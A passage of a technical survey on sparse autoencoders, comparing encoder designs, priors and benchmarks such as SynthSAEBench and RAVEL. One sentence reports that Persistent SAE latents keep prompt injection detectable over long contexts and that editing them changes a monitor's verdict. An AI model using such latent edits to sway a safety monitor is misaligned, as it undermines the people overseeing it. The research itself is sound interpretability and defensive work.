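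The main drawback is more hedging, because the smallest group is itself a very narrow autoencoder. With the probabilities from the single-atom example, a smallest group of one latent would again do best with an atom close to p + 0.30c. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder row, while absorption adds a negative one. They therefore weighted each group's loss separately so that the two effects could cancel.

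In an artificial example with one parent feature and three child features, a Matryoshka autoencoder was nearly perfect when its inner group of latents had a weight of 0.25. A version trained on Gemma-2-2b had five groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and each group had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. It did better than both an ordinary autoencoder and a standard Matryoshka autoencoder on several tests, including concept detection, and absorption stayed low. One test of removing spurious concepts favoured larger weights on the inner groups, which the researchers could not explain. A single weight per group cannot balance every family of features, because the right balance depends on how often each child appears with its parent.

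The cost model in *HiPACE* suggests another drawback. If the smallest group fixes an atom on the parent direction, a latent for a child's specific part is worth activating only if it reduces the error by more than λ, which requires α² > λ. In the example from the table, the children drop out once λ exceeds 0.25, compared with 0.5 before. Zhang and colleagues derive this informally, but their simulations agree with it.

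### SynthSAEBench

Small artificial examples show that a fault can occur, but they usually contain only one kind of dependence. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to combine correlation, hierarchy and superposition at a larger scale, with known true features. On average, 34 of its 16,384 features are active on each input.

To decide which features fire, the program first draws one normally distributed number per feature. These numbers are correlated, and feature i fires if its number exceeds

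τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the intended firing rate. A feature with a rate of 5%, for example, fires above 1.645. The correlation matrix has the form FFᵀ plus a diagonal matrix, where F has 25 columns. In effect, 25 hidden factors raise or lower the chances of many features at once, much as the topic of a text would. This also avoids storing a separate correlation for each of the 134 million pairs.

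The program then imposes a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees with up to three levels below the root. It turns off any child whose parent is off. If several children of the same parent are on, it keeps one at random, since an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength scales with its parent's. Because these rules make children fire less often, the program raises their initial rates.

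The recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for language models, so the test includes hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use F1 to score how well each latent's firing matches that of the true feature closest to its atom, and MCC to score the atoms.

Matryoshka autoencoders with BatchTopK had the best F1 and MCC, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but explained relatively little variance. JumpReLU and ordinary BatchTopK performed similarly throughout. Matching pursuit, a stronger encoder that selects latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. In all designs, latents at higher L0 fired more often both when their feature was present and when it was absent.

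Stronger correlations between the features raised the explained variance and slightly lowered F1. Both effects are expected from hedging, where a latent reconstructs part of a correlated feature and so represents its own feature less accurately. Varying the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy left the ranking of the designs broadly unchanged. The ranking may not fully carry over to language models, because the true features here are linear by construction and nobody knows how strong the correlations in a real network are.

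Linear probes trained with the true labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Each probe, like a JumpReLU latent, computes one weighted sum and applies a cutoff, so a one-pass encoder could detect most features in these data far more accurately than any of the trained autoencoders did. The probes have an advantage because they learn from labels and do not have to reconstruct the input. Even so, the result indicates that most of the shortfall comes from the encoder rows and atoms that training finds, and much less from the limits of a single projection.

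## Do stronger encoders find better features?

Even where one weighted sum per latent would be enough, a stronger encoder could find better codes for a given dictionary. Because training updates the atoms based on these codes, better codes might also lead to a better dictionary.

### A case that misleads the scores

Take three atoms of length one:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0)

d₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

d₃ = (0.6, −0.64, 0.48)

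The dot product of d₁ with both d₂ and d₃ is 0.6, while the dot product of d₂ and d₃ is −0.152. If only the second and third features are present, each at strength 1, then x = d₂ + d₃ = (1.2, 0.16, 0.48), and the correct code is (0, 1, 1).

The dot products of x with the atoms are 1.2, 0.848 and 0.848. The absent feature has the largest dot product because each of the two present features adds 0.6 to it. If the encoder rows equal the atoms, ReLU turns on all three latents, while TopK with k = 2 keeps the absent feature's latent and drops one of the two correct ones.

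A trained one-pass encoder can avoid this error because, with three atoms in three dimensions, it can cancel all the cross-talk. With the row (1, −0.75, −2.25), the first latent exactly equals its feature's strength for any combination of the three features. But this row is 2.6 times as long as the atom, so it amplifies noise by the same factor.

### Adding a hidden layer

An MLP encoder puts a layer of hidden units between the input and the latents:

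z = ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x))

The decoder stays linear. The hidden units allow the encoder to make a correction only when it applies. In the earlier example with the wet lawn, the sprinkler's score should fall by 2 if it is raining, however wet the roof is. Two hidden units can come close to this by computing

h = ReLU(roof − 1) − ReLU(roof − 2)

which is 0 up to a roof wetness of 1 and stays at 1 from 2 upwards. The score lawn − 2h then subtracts the rain's contribution once, whereas a single weighted sum keeps subtracting more as the roof gets wetter.

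O'Neill and colleagues tested MLP encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. When the encoders learned from the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher on MCC than a one-layer encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the autoencoders had to learn the dictionary as well, the MLP's codes were only slightly better than the one-layer encoder's, but its dictionary was about 10% better.

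### Searching for the code

Inference-time optimisation keeps a trained autoencoder's dictionary but replaces its encoder with a search run on each input. In the three-atom example, minimising the sparse coding objective that ISTA uses, with λ = 0.01, gives a code of about (0.03, 0.97, 0.97). The search finds the right explanation because it compares whole codes instead of scoring each latent separately. The false strength of 0.03 arises because the penalty shrinks the two correct strengths, leaving a remainder that resembles the first atom just enough to activate its latent. The false strength is 2.75λ, so it disappears as λ approaches zero.

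The search can be slow. ISTA with a step size of 0.5 first raises the strength of the wrong latent to 0.64 and needs 61 iterations to bring it below 0.1. FISTA is a faster variant that adds momentum to the updates.

Another way to save time is to unroll the search into a network with a fixed number of layers. ISTA's update has the form

z ← ReLU(Sz + Wx − θ)

with S = I − αDᵀD, W = αDᵀ and θ = αλ. Gregor and LeCun's LISTA (learned ISTA) keeps this form but learns S, W and θ, so that a few layers come close to the result of many iterations. The off-diagonal entries of S allow active latents to inhibit others with similar atoms. O'Neill and colleagues note that their impossibility theorem does not apply to such networks, because each layer refines the previous estimate. LISTA has a practical drawback for large dictionaries, since S has one entry for every pair of latents. With 16,384 latents,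 that is 268 million entries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also point out that LISTA takes the dictionary as given, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn it.

### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit builds the code one latent at a time. It starts with the remainder r = x and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the dot product of r with every atom and choose the atom d with the highest one, s.
2. Add s to the strength of that atom's latent.
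3. Subtract s·d from r.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) uses this procedure as the encoder of a sparse autoencoder called MP-SAE. If the atoms have length one, each step lowers the squared error by s² and leaves a remainder perpendicular to the atom just used. The reconstruction therefore improves with every step, and one can change L0 after training, which works poorly with TopK.

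In the three-atom example, matching pursuit wrongly starts with the first latent, at strength 1.2. This leaves a remainder of (0, 0.16, 0.48), and the scores become 0, 0.128 and 0.128. The next step adds one of the correct latents, but only at strength 0.128, because the first latent has accounted for most of the input. If the procedure accepts only positive scores, it can never lower the first latent's strength, and the code ends up near (1.2, 0.15, 0.15).

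Matching pursuit therefore explains away in only one direction, because earlier choices affect later ones but are not corrected by later evidence. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant that requires more computation, refits all the chosen strengths after each step. In this example, it reaches (0, 1, 1) once it has chosen all three atoms.

| Encoder | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, rows equal to the atoms | (1.2, 0.848, 0.848) | 1.04 |
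| TopK with k = 2, same rows | (1.2, 0.848, 0) | 0.76 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | (1.2, 0.128, 0) | 0.24 |
| L1 search, λ = 0.01 | (0.03, 0.97, 0.97) | 0.00035 |

TopK and matching pursuit activate the same two latents, one of which is wrong, but matching pursuit's reconstruction error is a third of TopK's. A stronger encoder can therefore improve the reconstruction without choosing better latents.

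### Results on language models

O'Neill and colleagues compared three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 latents and 406 million training tokens. One was a standard ReLU encoder, and another was an MLP with 8,448 hidden units. The third was the locally competitive algorithm, a search in which active latents inhibit others in proportion to their overlap.

To measure interpretability, the team sampled 500 latents from each of the three encoders. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each latent from the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output tokens it promoted or suppressed. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The median F1 was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for the other two. The MLP encoder also had a slightly lower reconstruction error than the ReLU encoder (0.055 against 0.061) with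 fewer active latents (31 against 36), but more of its latents were dead (22% against 11%).

This is good evidence that a more complex encoder need not make latents harder to explain, but weaker evidence that it finds better features. The explanations relied on the strongest activations, so a latent could score well even if its weaker activations made no sense. An MLP encoder might also compute properties that the language model never uses, which this test would not detect. O'Neill and colleagues write that the MLP's advantage still needs an explanation and that poor tuning probably held back the locally competitive algorithm. They did not include TopK or JumpReLU in the comparison. The MLP encoder also has about 149 million weights, compared with 13 million for the one-layer encoder.

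Matching pursuit has had mostly discouraging results on language models. In December 2025 tests cited by Vafaii and colleagues, Chanin trained autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. At L0s of both 85 and 265, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders. But it had much more absorption, and its latents were worse at detecting known concepts, both in classifiers that used 1 latent and in those that used 16. The slower matching pursuit runs took about a day on one GPU, compared with about two hours for an ordinary autoencoder, because every step compares the remainder with the whole dictionary.

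The absorption result seems to conflict with the purpose of MP-SAE, which Costa and colleagues designed for hierarchical concepts. On artificial trees in which siblings overlapped but different levels were perpendicular, it was the only autoencoder they tested that preserved both relations. But matching pursuit can make absorption easier. With the absorbed dictionary from the earlier example, p and (p + c)/√2, the input p + c gives scores of 1 and 1.41, so matching pursuit chooses the merged atom, which reconstructs the input exactly, and the parent's latent stays off. A ReLU encoder has to learn the row p − c to get the same result, whereas matching pursuit needs only the atoms. The tests on Gemma were informal and covered only a few runs, but this explanation fits both the better reconstruction and the higher absorption they found.

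Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, also found mixed results. Vafaii and colleagues report that extra ISTA steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK autoencoders but hardly changed how well their latents detected concepts. Replacing the encoder with ISTA worsened feature splitting in one setting and increased the number of dead latents in another. But on Pythia-160M, both ways of using ISTA made latents more selective for particular concepts and generally improved interventions on the model's output. Sun and colleagues also proposed an autoencoder with several groups of one-pass encoders. On a Gemma model, it had no dead latents but detected concepts worse than a standard autoencoder.

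### Is the dictionary the bottleneck?

If better inference on an existing dictionary helps so little, the dictionary may be the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known true dictionary. They withheld certain combinations of features from training and used them to test generalisation.

Given the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features well at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. A classifier trained on its codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. The features can therefore be recovered from the activations alone when the dictionary is correct.

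The team then compared three ways to compute codes with the dictionaries of trained sparse autoencoders: the original encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the encoder's output. Neither version of FISTA meaningfully improved recovery, because many of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. This fits a smaller experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, in which a per-input search beat every trained encoder when it used the true dictionary, but was no better than a standard encoder when it used the autoencoder's dictionary.

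This test only measures what better inference adds after training. It holds fixed a dictionary that was trained with the one-pass encoder, so the encoder could still be responsible for the wrong atoms. Checking this requires using the stronger inference during training too.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a classical method, DL-FISTA, which alternates between finding codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary. With 100 features, 10 of them active in 47 dimensions, its MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. Sparse autoencoders did not match it with any amount of data the team tried. With 5,000 features, however, DL-FISTA's atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its MCC was similar to that of the autoencoders. Better inference during training can therefore help a lot on small problems, but it does not by itself solve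 dictionary learning on large ones.

On real activations, DL-FISTA's advantage was small. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using its 16,384 latents averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% for the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, the three averages were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. None of these tasks withheld combinations of concepts from training, the case in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect one-pass encoders to do worst.

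### BeFOND's inference

Vafaii and colleagues changed both inference and dictionary learning in their model, BeFOND. It has no encoder weights. Each latent is simply on or off, and the model stores the log-odds uᵢ that latent i is on, which correspond to a probability rᵢ. The log-odds start from a learned estimate of how often the latent fires. If the noise in each entry of x has variance 1, each step is

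uᵢ ← uᵢ + η [dᵢ·x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ_{j≠i} (dᵢ·dⱼ) rⱼ]

where η is the step size. The expression in brackets is half the amount by which the squared error would fall if latent i turned fully on, given the current probabilities of the others. The last term produces explaining away. If latent j is probably on and its atom overlaps with dᵢ, latent i has less left to explain. All latents update at once and many times, so a latent that rises early can fall again later, which matching pursuit does not allow if it accepts only positive scores.

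Even so, BeFOND can settle on the wrong answer. In the three-atom example, the expressions in brackets for the first two latents are

0.7 − 0.6(r₂ + r₃)

0.348 − 0.6r₁ + 0.152r₃

and the third latent's is like the second's. At the correct code, (0, 1, 1), they equal −0.5 and 0.5, so no latent changes. But at (1, 0, 0) they equal 0.7 and −0.252, so the first latent stays on and keeps the other two off. If all three start with the same low probability and the steps are small, the first latent rises fastest and BeFOND ends up at (1, 0, 0).

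Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that when atoms are long relative to the noise, there can be several such resting points, one for each competing explanation. Their proof that BeFOND's inference beats every single-projection encoder applies only when there is a single best solution, and only to a version of the algorithm that keeps pulling the log-odds back towards their starting values.

### How BeFOND learns its atoms

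After a random number of inference steps, the training program holds the codes fixed and updates the atoms. Ordinary gradient descent learns rare features slowly, because a feature active on 0.05% of inputs contributes 800 times less often than one active on 40%. BeFOND in effect divides out this difference in frequency by using the natural gradient. Here, that means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a matrix that records how often each latent, and each pair of latents, is expected to fire.

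Vafaii and colleagues prove that all the errors in the atoms then shrink at the same rate if the codes stay fixed and the expected firing matches the actual firing. With ordinary gradient descent, the slowest error takes at least 800 times as long to shrink as the fastest for this range of frequencies. Adam, the optimiser that most sparse autoencoders use, already adjusts the size of each update. In a simplified analysis with known codes, it reduces the minimum ratio to about 28, the square root of 800.

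### RAVEL and sparse probing

The evaluation of BeFOND on a language model used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and two tests from SAEBench. One of these, sparse probing, measures how well a few latents detect a known concept. For each of 113 tasks, it selects the one or five latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a classifier on only those latents.

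RAVEL measures whether intervening on latents can change one attribute the model represents without changing others, such as the country it associates with a city but not the language. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how well the others stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two.

The table shows the results for dictionaries of about 524,000 latents. All the models were trained on 50 million tokens except the one from Gemma Scope, which was trained on 8 billion. The mean-field baseline also infers its codes iteratively but learns its dictionary with Adam.

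| Model | RAVEL | Accuracy with one latent | Accuracy with five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.817 |
| Gemma Scope, JumpReLU | 0.756 | 0.774 | 0.811 |
| BatchTopK | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.786 |

BeFOND's lead on RAVEL is large compared with the variation between training runs, which was 0.004 or less for BeFOND and BatchTopK. BeFOND beat BatchTopK on both parts of the score, with 0.800 against 0.719 for cause and 0.854 against 0.776 for isolation. BeFOND also led at every smaller width, and its score rose from 0.786 to 0.827 as the dictionary grew from 16,384 latents, while BatchTopK's rose only from 0.729 to 0.748.

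The gains are much smaller on sparse probing. When both dictionaries had 16,384 latents, probes using a single BeFOND latent were slightly more accurate than those using a single BatchTopK latent, but worse at ranking positive examples above negative ones (0.781 against 0.798). This may be because BeFOND's latents are nearly binary and so carry little information about how strongly a concept is present.

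Sparse probing accuracy peaked within the first few inference steps, whereas RAVEL scores generally improved with more steps. Explaining away may therefore matter more for changing one attribute without affecting others than for detecting a concept.

### What the extra computation costs

At the largest width, BeFOND took 989 seconds to train on the first million tokens, about 14 times as long as the 70 seconds BatchTopK took on the same eight GPUs. At that rate, training BeFOND on 50 million tokens takes about as much computation as training BatchTopK on 700 million. Gemma Scope used 8 billion tokens, 160 times as many as BeFOND, but if JumpReLU trains about as fast as BatchTopK, Gemma Scope's training took only about 11 times as much computation.

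More training data would probably not have closed the gap for the one-pass encoders. The Gemma Scope autoencoder was trained on 160 times as much data as the BatchTopK one and scored only 0.008 higher on RAVEL, although the two also differ in other ways.

Stronger encoders also need extra compute after training. An ordinary encoder multiplies the input by one large matrix. Each BeFOND step needs about two such multiplications, so the ten steps used on Gemma take roughly 20 times as much compute as an ordinary encoder. Matching pursuit needs about one multiplication for every active latent.

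### Which change matters more?

The mean-field baseline is the clearest sign that iterative inference is not enough on real activations, because it scored below BatchTopK on RAVEL at all four widths. But its training was unstable, and its scores at the largest width varied much more between runs, so its results may underestimate what iterative inference could achieve with Adam.

Vafaii and colleagues also tested how much competition between latents matters by removing the dᵢ·dⱼ terms. With 4,096 latents on a 256-dimensional version of SynthSAEBench, where overlap is high, this lowered MCC from 0.69 to 0.28. Keeping only the terms through which latents excite one another also gave 0.28, with nearly every latent active.

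Removing the interaction terms from BeFOND shows that it needs inhibition, but this ablation overstates its advantage over ordinary autoencoders. In the ablated version, each latent compares the input x only with its own atom, whereas a trained encoder can cancel common cross-talk between latents. BatchTopK, which has a trained encoder, reached an MCC of 0.49 on the same data.

Comparing the methods across different amounts of overlap is fairer. When the number of dimensions fell from 768 to 384, MCC fell by about 0.10 for BatchTopK but by only 0.01 for BeFOND and matching pursuit, the two methods that explain away. However, it also fell by only 0.01 for a plain ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, which does not explain away, although it started from a lower score.

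In dictionary learning, BeFOND had a higher MCC after 1,000 updates than a version with the same inference but an ordinary gradient for the atoms had after 100,000. Ordinary gradient descent is a weak comparison, however. On the same data, the mean-field baseline reached an MCC of 0.78 with Adam, much closer to BeFOND's 0.90.

The most informative results come from training the one-pass autoencoders in different ways on a version of SynthSAEBench with one latent for each of the 16,384 features. The team first used standard training recipes, then improved ones that revive dead latents more aggressively, lower the learning rate towards the end of training and aim for a different L0.

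| Method | MCC | F1 on the rarest quarter of features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.952 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.813 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matryoshka, standard | 0.583 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, improved | 0.841 | 0.846 | 495 |
| BatchTopK, standard | 0.536 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, improved | 0.812 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, standard | 0.483 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
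| JumpReLU, improved | 0.861 | 0.729 | 367 |

The improved training recipe closed about 90% of the gap in MCC between JumpReLU and BeFOND, even though JumpReLU still computed each latent from one weighted sum. With standard training, nearly half of JumpReLU's latents were dead. Most of BeFOND's apparent advantage on these data therefore came from poor training of JumpReLU. Each improved result comes from a single run, but the changes are far larger than the usual differences between runs.

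BeFOND still detected features better than the improved JumpReLU autoencoder, with an average F1 of 0.97 compared with 0.85 across all features. Better inference may explain part of this difference, but on a similar version of the benchmark, the supervised linear probes did about as well as BeFOND on the most common features.

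## Can dependence between latents be built into the model?

None of the models described so far has a prior that makes some combinations of latents more likely than others. BeFOND's latents compete, but only because their atoms overlap. The knowledge that text about Paris is usually also about France can be built into the prior, the encoder or the decoder. A prior can penalize a code for Paris with France less than a code for Paris with plumbing. An encoder can use evidence for Paris when it computes the strength of France. A decoder can add a term to the reconstruction only when both latents are active.

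Training with a loss that favors the Paris and France latents being active together does not change the form of the encoder. If it is an ordinary ReLU encoder, each latent still depends on one weighted sum of the input.

### Pairwise priors

Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, add a term for every pair of latents to the sparse coding objective. Without their adjustments for noise, and with the same λ for every latent, it is

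½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ + ½ zᵀMz

where M is a symmetric matrix with one entry for each pair. Multiplied out, the last term contributes Mᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ for latents i and j. If Mᵢⱼ is negative, activating both lowers the objective, so the prior favours the pair. If it is positive, the prior discourages the pair.

Suppose the atoms for Paris and France are perpendicular, their true strengths are 2 and 0.4, and λ = 0.5. With M = 0, the best code has Paris at 1.5 and leaves France out, because an atom's strength has to exceed 0.5 for it to be included. Setting the pair's entry in M to −0.2 lowers France's cutoff to 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.2, and the best code then has Paris at 1.54 and France at 0.21. An entry of +0.2 raises France's cutoff to 0.8. If Paris is absent, France's cutoff is 0.5 in every case.

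The ISTA update for this objective is

z ← ReLU(z + α[Dᵀx − (DᵀD + M)z − λ])

The overlap between decoder directions, given by DᵀD, and the learned couplings in M affect the code in the same way, so they can cancel each other. On the first step z is zero, so M has no effect and the update is the usual ReLU encoder. A pairwise prior therefore requires either several inference steps or an encoder trained to approximate them.

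Yun and colleagues use the full search. To train the model, they add noise to an image, search for the best code of the noisy version, and adjust D, M and λ to bring the reconstruction closer to the clean image. This avoids the integral over all possible codes that maximum likelihood would require. The model also learns a weight for M at each noise level, which grows with the noise, as it should when the evidence gets weaker.

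On natural images, the atoms became small oriented edges, and M learned to favour pairs of edges that lie along a common line. Yun and colleagues also tested an otherwise identical model with M fixed at zero. It filled noisy, empty regions with spurious edges, while the full model suppressed isolated edges and joined up real contours. The full model removed noise about as well as a U-Net, a standard image network, with the same number of parameters. This is good evidence that a pairwise prior can learn useful dependence, at least where the dependence has a simple geometric form.

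On photographs of faces, over 30% of the latents ended up with atoms of almost zero length. These latents add nothing visible to the image and affect it only through M, yet disabling their interactions made denoising much worse at high noise. They seem to coordinate distant parts of the face. In an interpretability tool, a person could not learn what such latents mean from their atoms.

The idea is older than sparse autoencoders. In 2007, Garrigues and Olshausen published a method for learning connections between latents in a sparse coding model of images, and other researchers had earlier used fixed groups or neighbourhoods of latents to similar effect. But no one appears to have trained a pairwise prior on language-model activations. Bhalla and colleagues' Ising couplings have the same pairwise form, but they describe the latents of an autoencoder that has already been trained. *Graph-Regularized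 Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) adds a penalty to the training loss of autoencoders for language models, based on a graph of which neurons respond to the same prompts. The penalty smooths the atoms across linked neurons but leaves the prior on the latents unchanged.

One obstacle is the size of M, which has about 4.3 billion entries for 65,536 latents. Rare latents also provide too little data to learn from. Two latents that each fire on one token in 100,000 would fire together by chance once in 10 billion tokens, so a billion tokens could not show whether they exclude each other.

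### Dependence across tokens

Dependence over time is easier to model, because often the same latent stays relevant from one token to the next. In *Priors in Time*, a weighted combination of the activation vectors of the previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of the current one. The paper's Temporal SAE therefore splits the code for token t into a predictable part p and a novel part n:

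xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

nₜ = σ(Dᵀ(xₜ − Dpₜ))

An attention layer computes the predicted part, pₜ, from the earlier tokens, and σ is TopK or BatchTopK. Only the novel part, nₜ, has to be sparse. The prior now assumes that the novel parts are independent over time, but the full codes can be correlated. The encoder now uses the context and encodes only what is not predicted from it, while the decoder stays linear.

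On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE reconstructed simple stories slightly better than BatchTopK (a normalised error of 0.139 against 0.152), matched it on web text, and was slightly worse on code. It was also better at parsing sentences whose first reading is wrong and at finding boundaries between events. But pₜ is not sparse, so the Temporal SAE has an advantage in the reconstruction comparison, and a person can no longer read the whole representation as a short list of latents.

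*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes a much smaller change. A BatchTopK encoder computes the activations aⱼ from the current token alone. Each latent j also has a state hⱼ, which carries over part of its previous value:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t)

x̂(t) = W_dec h(t) + b

Here λⱼ is a learned persistence between 0 and 0.999, not a sparsity penalty. If a latent with λⱼ = 0.9 fires once at strength 10, its state is 1 on that token, 0.9 on the next and 0.81 on the one after, halving about every 6.6 tokens. With λⱼ = 0.999, halving takes 693 tokens. The loss has no new term, so training raises λⱼ only if carrying the latent forward improves later reconstructions.

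This connects each latent only to its own past, so an active Paris latent on one token cannot make a France latent more likely on the next. It adds 16,384 parameters to a dictionary of 16,384 latents, while the attention layer of the Temporal SAE adds about a billion. That is about as many as four matrices with an entry for every pair of latents would need, which is enough in principle to predict one latent from a different earlier one.

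On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, most latents learned short timescales and a few learned long ones. Reconstruction remained competitive. The decoder's input is the state, which normally has more non-zero entries than the 20 activations per token, but reconstruction was still competitive when the state was also limited to 20. A classifier using only the slowest latents predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as one using latents chosen with subject labels. In a test on prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a text are meant to take over a model, slow latents kept the injection detectable over long contexts, and changing them altered a monitor's verdict.

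The fixed decay is a limitation when a document changes subject abruptly, because nothing in the equation can reset a latent's state. A latent with λⱼ = 0.99 still has half its old state 69 tokens later, whereas an attention layer can stop using the earlier tokens at once.

### Spatial-SAE

For images, Mencattini and colleagues write the code of each patch i as the sum of a smooth code sᵢ, which neighbouring patches should share, and a local code rᵢ for edges, small objects and other details. Their Spatial-SAE has the loss

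½ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D(sᵢ + rᵢ)‖² + λ_S Σᵢ ‖sᵢ‖₁ + λ_R Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖₁ + (μ/2)[Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²]

The sums with weights wᵢⱼ run over neighbouring patches. The first penalizes differences between neighbours' smooth codes, and the last rewards differences between their local codes. The term with κ keeps the penalty on the local codes from becoming negative.

Suppose two neighbouring patches both show grass, at strength 1. If the same latent represents both, their smooth codes are identical and ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² is 0. If each patch uses a different latent, the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. An ordinary autoencoder has the same loss in both cases, so its loss doesn't discourage splitting grass among several latents. As in a Persistent SAE, the new terms connect a latent only with itself at other positions.

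The encoder also uses the surrounding patches, estimating sᵢ by attention over them but not over patch i itself. It then subtracts the resulting reconstruction from xᵢ and encodes the remainder as rᵢ. Spatial-SAE thus changes the prior and the encoder but keeps a linear decoder.

Mencattini and colleagues tested Spatial-SAE on artificial 16 × 16 grids with known concepts, generated by a different process from the one the prior assumes. Concept recovery, measured by MCC, improved in an average of 288 out of 300 matched pairs of runs across four selection rules. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE beat the standard autoencoder.

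| Selection rule | MCC | F1 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

Some of the improvement could come from the new encoder alone, since its input covers more of the image. To check this, the team kept the two-part encoder but set μ to zero, which removes the spatial terms. Restoring them improved F1 across the whole range of settings, by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the prior itself helps.

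On activations from DINOv2, an image model, Spatial-SAE's latents matched labelled objects and regions better than the standard autoencoder's under all four rules. With TopK, the best latent for each class reached 65.4% of the F1 of a supervised linear probe, compared with 57.5% for the standard autoencoder. Spatial-SAE's reconstruction was worse, mainly in fine detail. The standard autoencoder's explained variance was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change fastest. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts are not found in this fine detail, but the comparison with labelled regions cannot show whether the image model uses it.

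### Signed latents

If two features point in opposite directions and never occur together, a single latent can represent both, using its sign to distinguish them. Ordinary sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative strengths, so they need one latent with atom d and another with atom −d. Zhu and colleagues remove this restriction in AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the scores are 5, −4, 3 and 1 and k = 2, AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4, while TopK keeps 5 and 3. In one of the paper's examples, a latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

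A signed latent makes two features mutually exclusive by representing one with positive values and the other with negative values, since a number cannot be both at once. The prior therefore assigns zero probability to both features being active together, and their decoder atoms point in opposite directions. The encoder still computes the latent's score from one weighted sum.

AbsTopK usually reconstructed better than TopK and JumpReLU on four language models, the largest being Qwen3-4B. It was also better for steering. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK. It also reduced general knowledge slightly less than TopK did. The comparisons are not entirely even, because AbsTopK can use twice as many directions with the same number of latents, and Zhu and colleagues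 set JumpReLU's sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* applies the idea to gated autoencoders. Each latent computes t = d·(x − b), and its gate is

+1 if αt + β > δ₊

−1 if αt + β < −δ₋

0 otherwise

As in the ordinary gated design, a separate path sets the strength, so the thresholds don't shrink it. If a share p of all features come in opposed pairs, the dictionary needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents, which is 10% fewer when p = 20%. Each latent has three extra parameters, so for activation vectors of 2,048 entries the total number of parameters falls once p exceeds about 0.3%.

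The researchers compared signed autoencoders with 16,384 latents to ordinary gated ones with 32,768, at three places in each of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At three of the six places, the signed version reconstructed at least as well at every L0 they compared. At the other three, its explained variance was at most 0.025 lower. The signed autoencoders thus seemed to need only half as many latents, but dead latents in the ordinary ones account for much of that difference. In the MLP output of SmolLM3-3B, up to 83.5% of the ordinary autoencoder's latents were dead. That left about 5,400 alive, fewer than in the signed autoencoder, where nearly all 16,384 were alive.

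Many signed latents do not represent a pair of opposites. Depending on location and width, between 4% and 77% of them fired often enough on both the positive and negative sides to measure, but a blind review rarely found a nameable opposition between the two sides. This may be superposition, with two rare, unrelated features sharing one axis. Someone who labels such a latent from its strongest positive examples would miss the other feature. Signed latents did better in steering, where changing one latent moved the model's output in both directions, which a pair of "opposite" non-negative latents did not do.

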